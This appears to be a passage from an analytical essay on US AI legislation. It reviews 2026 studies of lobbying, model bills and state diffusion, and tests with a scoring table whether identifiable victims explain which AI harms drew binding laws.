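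*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) searched 1,804 bills for wording from two model bills, one associated with Workday and one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. A handful each year resembled the Lawyers' Committee's text, including a 2024 bill in Congress. The number resembling Workday's fell sharply in 2025, though the data stop in mid-April and miss some of that year's bills. Copied wording is good evidence of who helped write a bill, but most of these bills never became law. The American Civil Liberties Union co-produced the research and also campaigns on the subject.

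Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 written comments that federal agencies received on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil-society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material through comments alone. The researchers did not test whether agencies followed the evidence. They also excluded organised mass-comment campaigns, where the size of a constituency would be most visible, and more than 10,000 short submissions, mostly from individuals.

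*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes how organisations complained that a data-transparency bill was too broad and put trade secrets at risk. Legislators then limited the bill to generative AI, added exceptions and let developers disclose general ranges instead of exact amounts of data. This sequence makes it plausible that the organisations influenced the changes, though legislators may also have found some of the objections convincing.

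*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found that wealthier, younger and Democratic-leaning states introduced more AI bills. The same researchers' later study found that bills failed less often in states with strong business conditions. They think businesses improve the drafting, but businesses might equally weaken bills until they can pass, and the study's method can't distinguish between these explanations. *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* found less AI policymaking where unemployment and inflation were rising, conditions unrelated to victims or campaigners.

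In preliminary results from UC Davis, a state is more likely to enact AI laws if its neighbours have done so. This finding may matter most for interpreting the table. If states copy each other, the 14 chatbot laws are not independent tests of whether grieving parents persuade legislators, and a few early successes could account for many of them.

### How one cell changes the answer

The fraud score excludes the Federal Communications Commission's 2024 ruling on robocalls with AI voices, because the ruling interprets an old statute. A different coder might include it, which would raise the fraud score from 1 to 3 because the ruling is in force nationwide and people who receive illegal calls can sue.

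| | Fraud scores 1 | Fraud scores 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Harms with named victims** | 4, 4, 1 | 4, 4, 3 |
| **Harms with few** | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| **Harms with none** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Gap between deepfakes and fraud** | 3 points | 1 point |

If fraud is scored 1, it is the clear exception to the theory that identifiable victims explain the record. If it is scored 3, every harm with identifiable victims scores at least as high as every harm without them, and the theory looks much better.

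The lower score seems more accurate, because the ruling does little to restrain criminals. A coder who counts old law for fraud should also count it for bias, since federal law against job discrimination applies nationwide and lets people sue. Bias would then score 3, the same as likeness, and the pair would no longer support Olson.

### Why seven cases can't settle it

The table's seven rows are too few to separate eight possible causes (the three main explanations and five rivals). Even if each cause were simply present or absent, there would be 256 combinations. The causes also tend to occur together. Sexual deepfakes had sympathetic victims, weak opposition, a clearly defined offence, a gap in existing law and support from both parties, and any of these could explain why they drew binding law.

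Named victims are not independent of the campaigns either. Organisations look for people whose stories will persuade legislators, then help those people find lawyers and bring them to hearings. Robert Williams became widely known partly because the American Civil Liberties Union sued on his behalf. A harm may lack named victims because nobody had the money to find them, so the victims column may partly measure how well organised the advocates were. Megan Garcia's lawsuit is better evidence for the victims theory, since it came before most of the campaign for chatbot laws.

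Whoever codes these cases already knows how they ended, which can influence how they score doubtful entries. The scoring would be fairer if coders saw only the evidence from before each vote.

Some scores will change without another vote. SB 947 should gain a point when it takes effect, presumably on 1 January 2027. The Illinois audits will raise the score for catastrophe to 2 when they begin in 2028, unless Congress or a court stops them.
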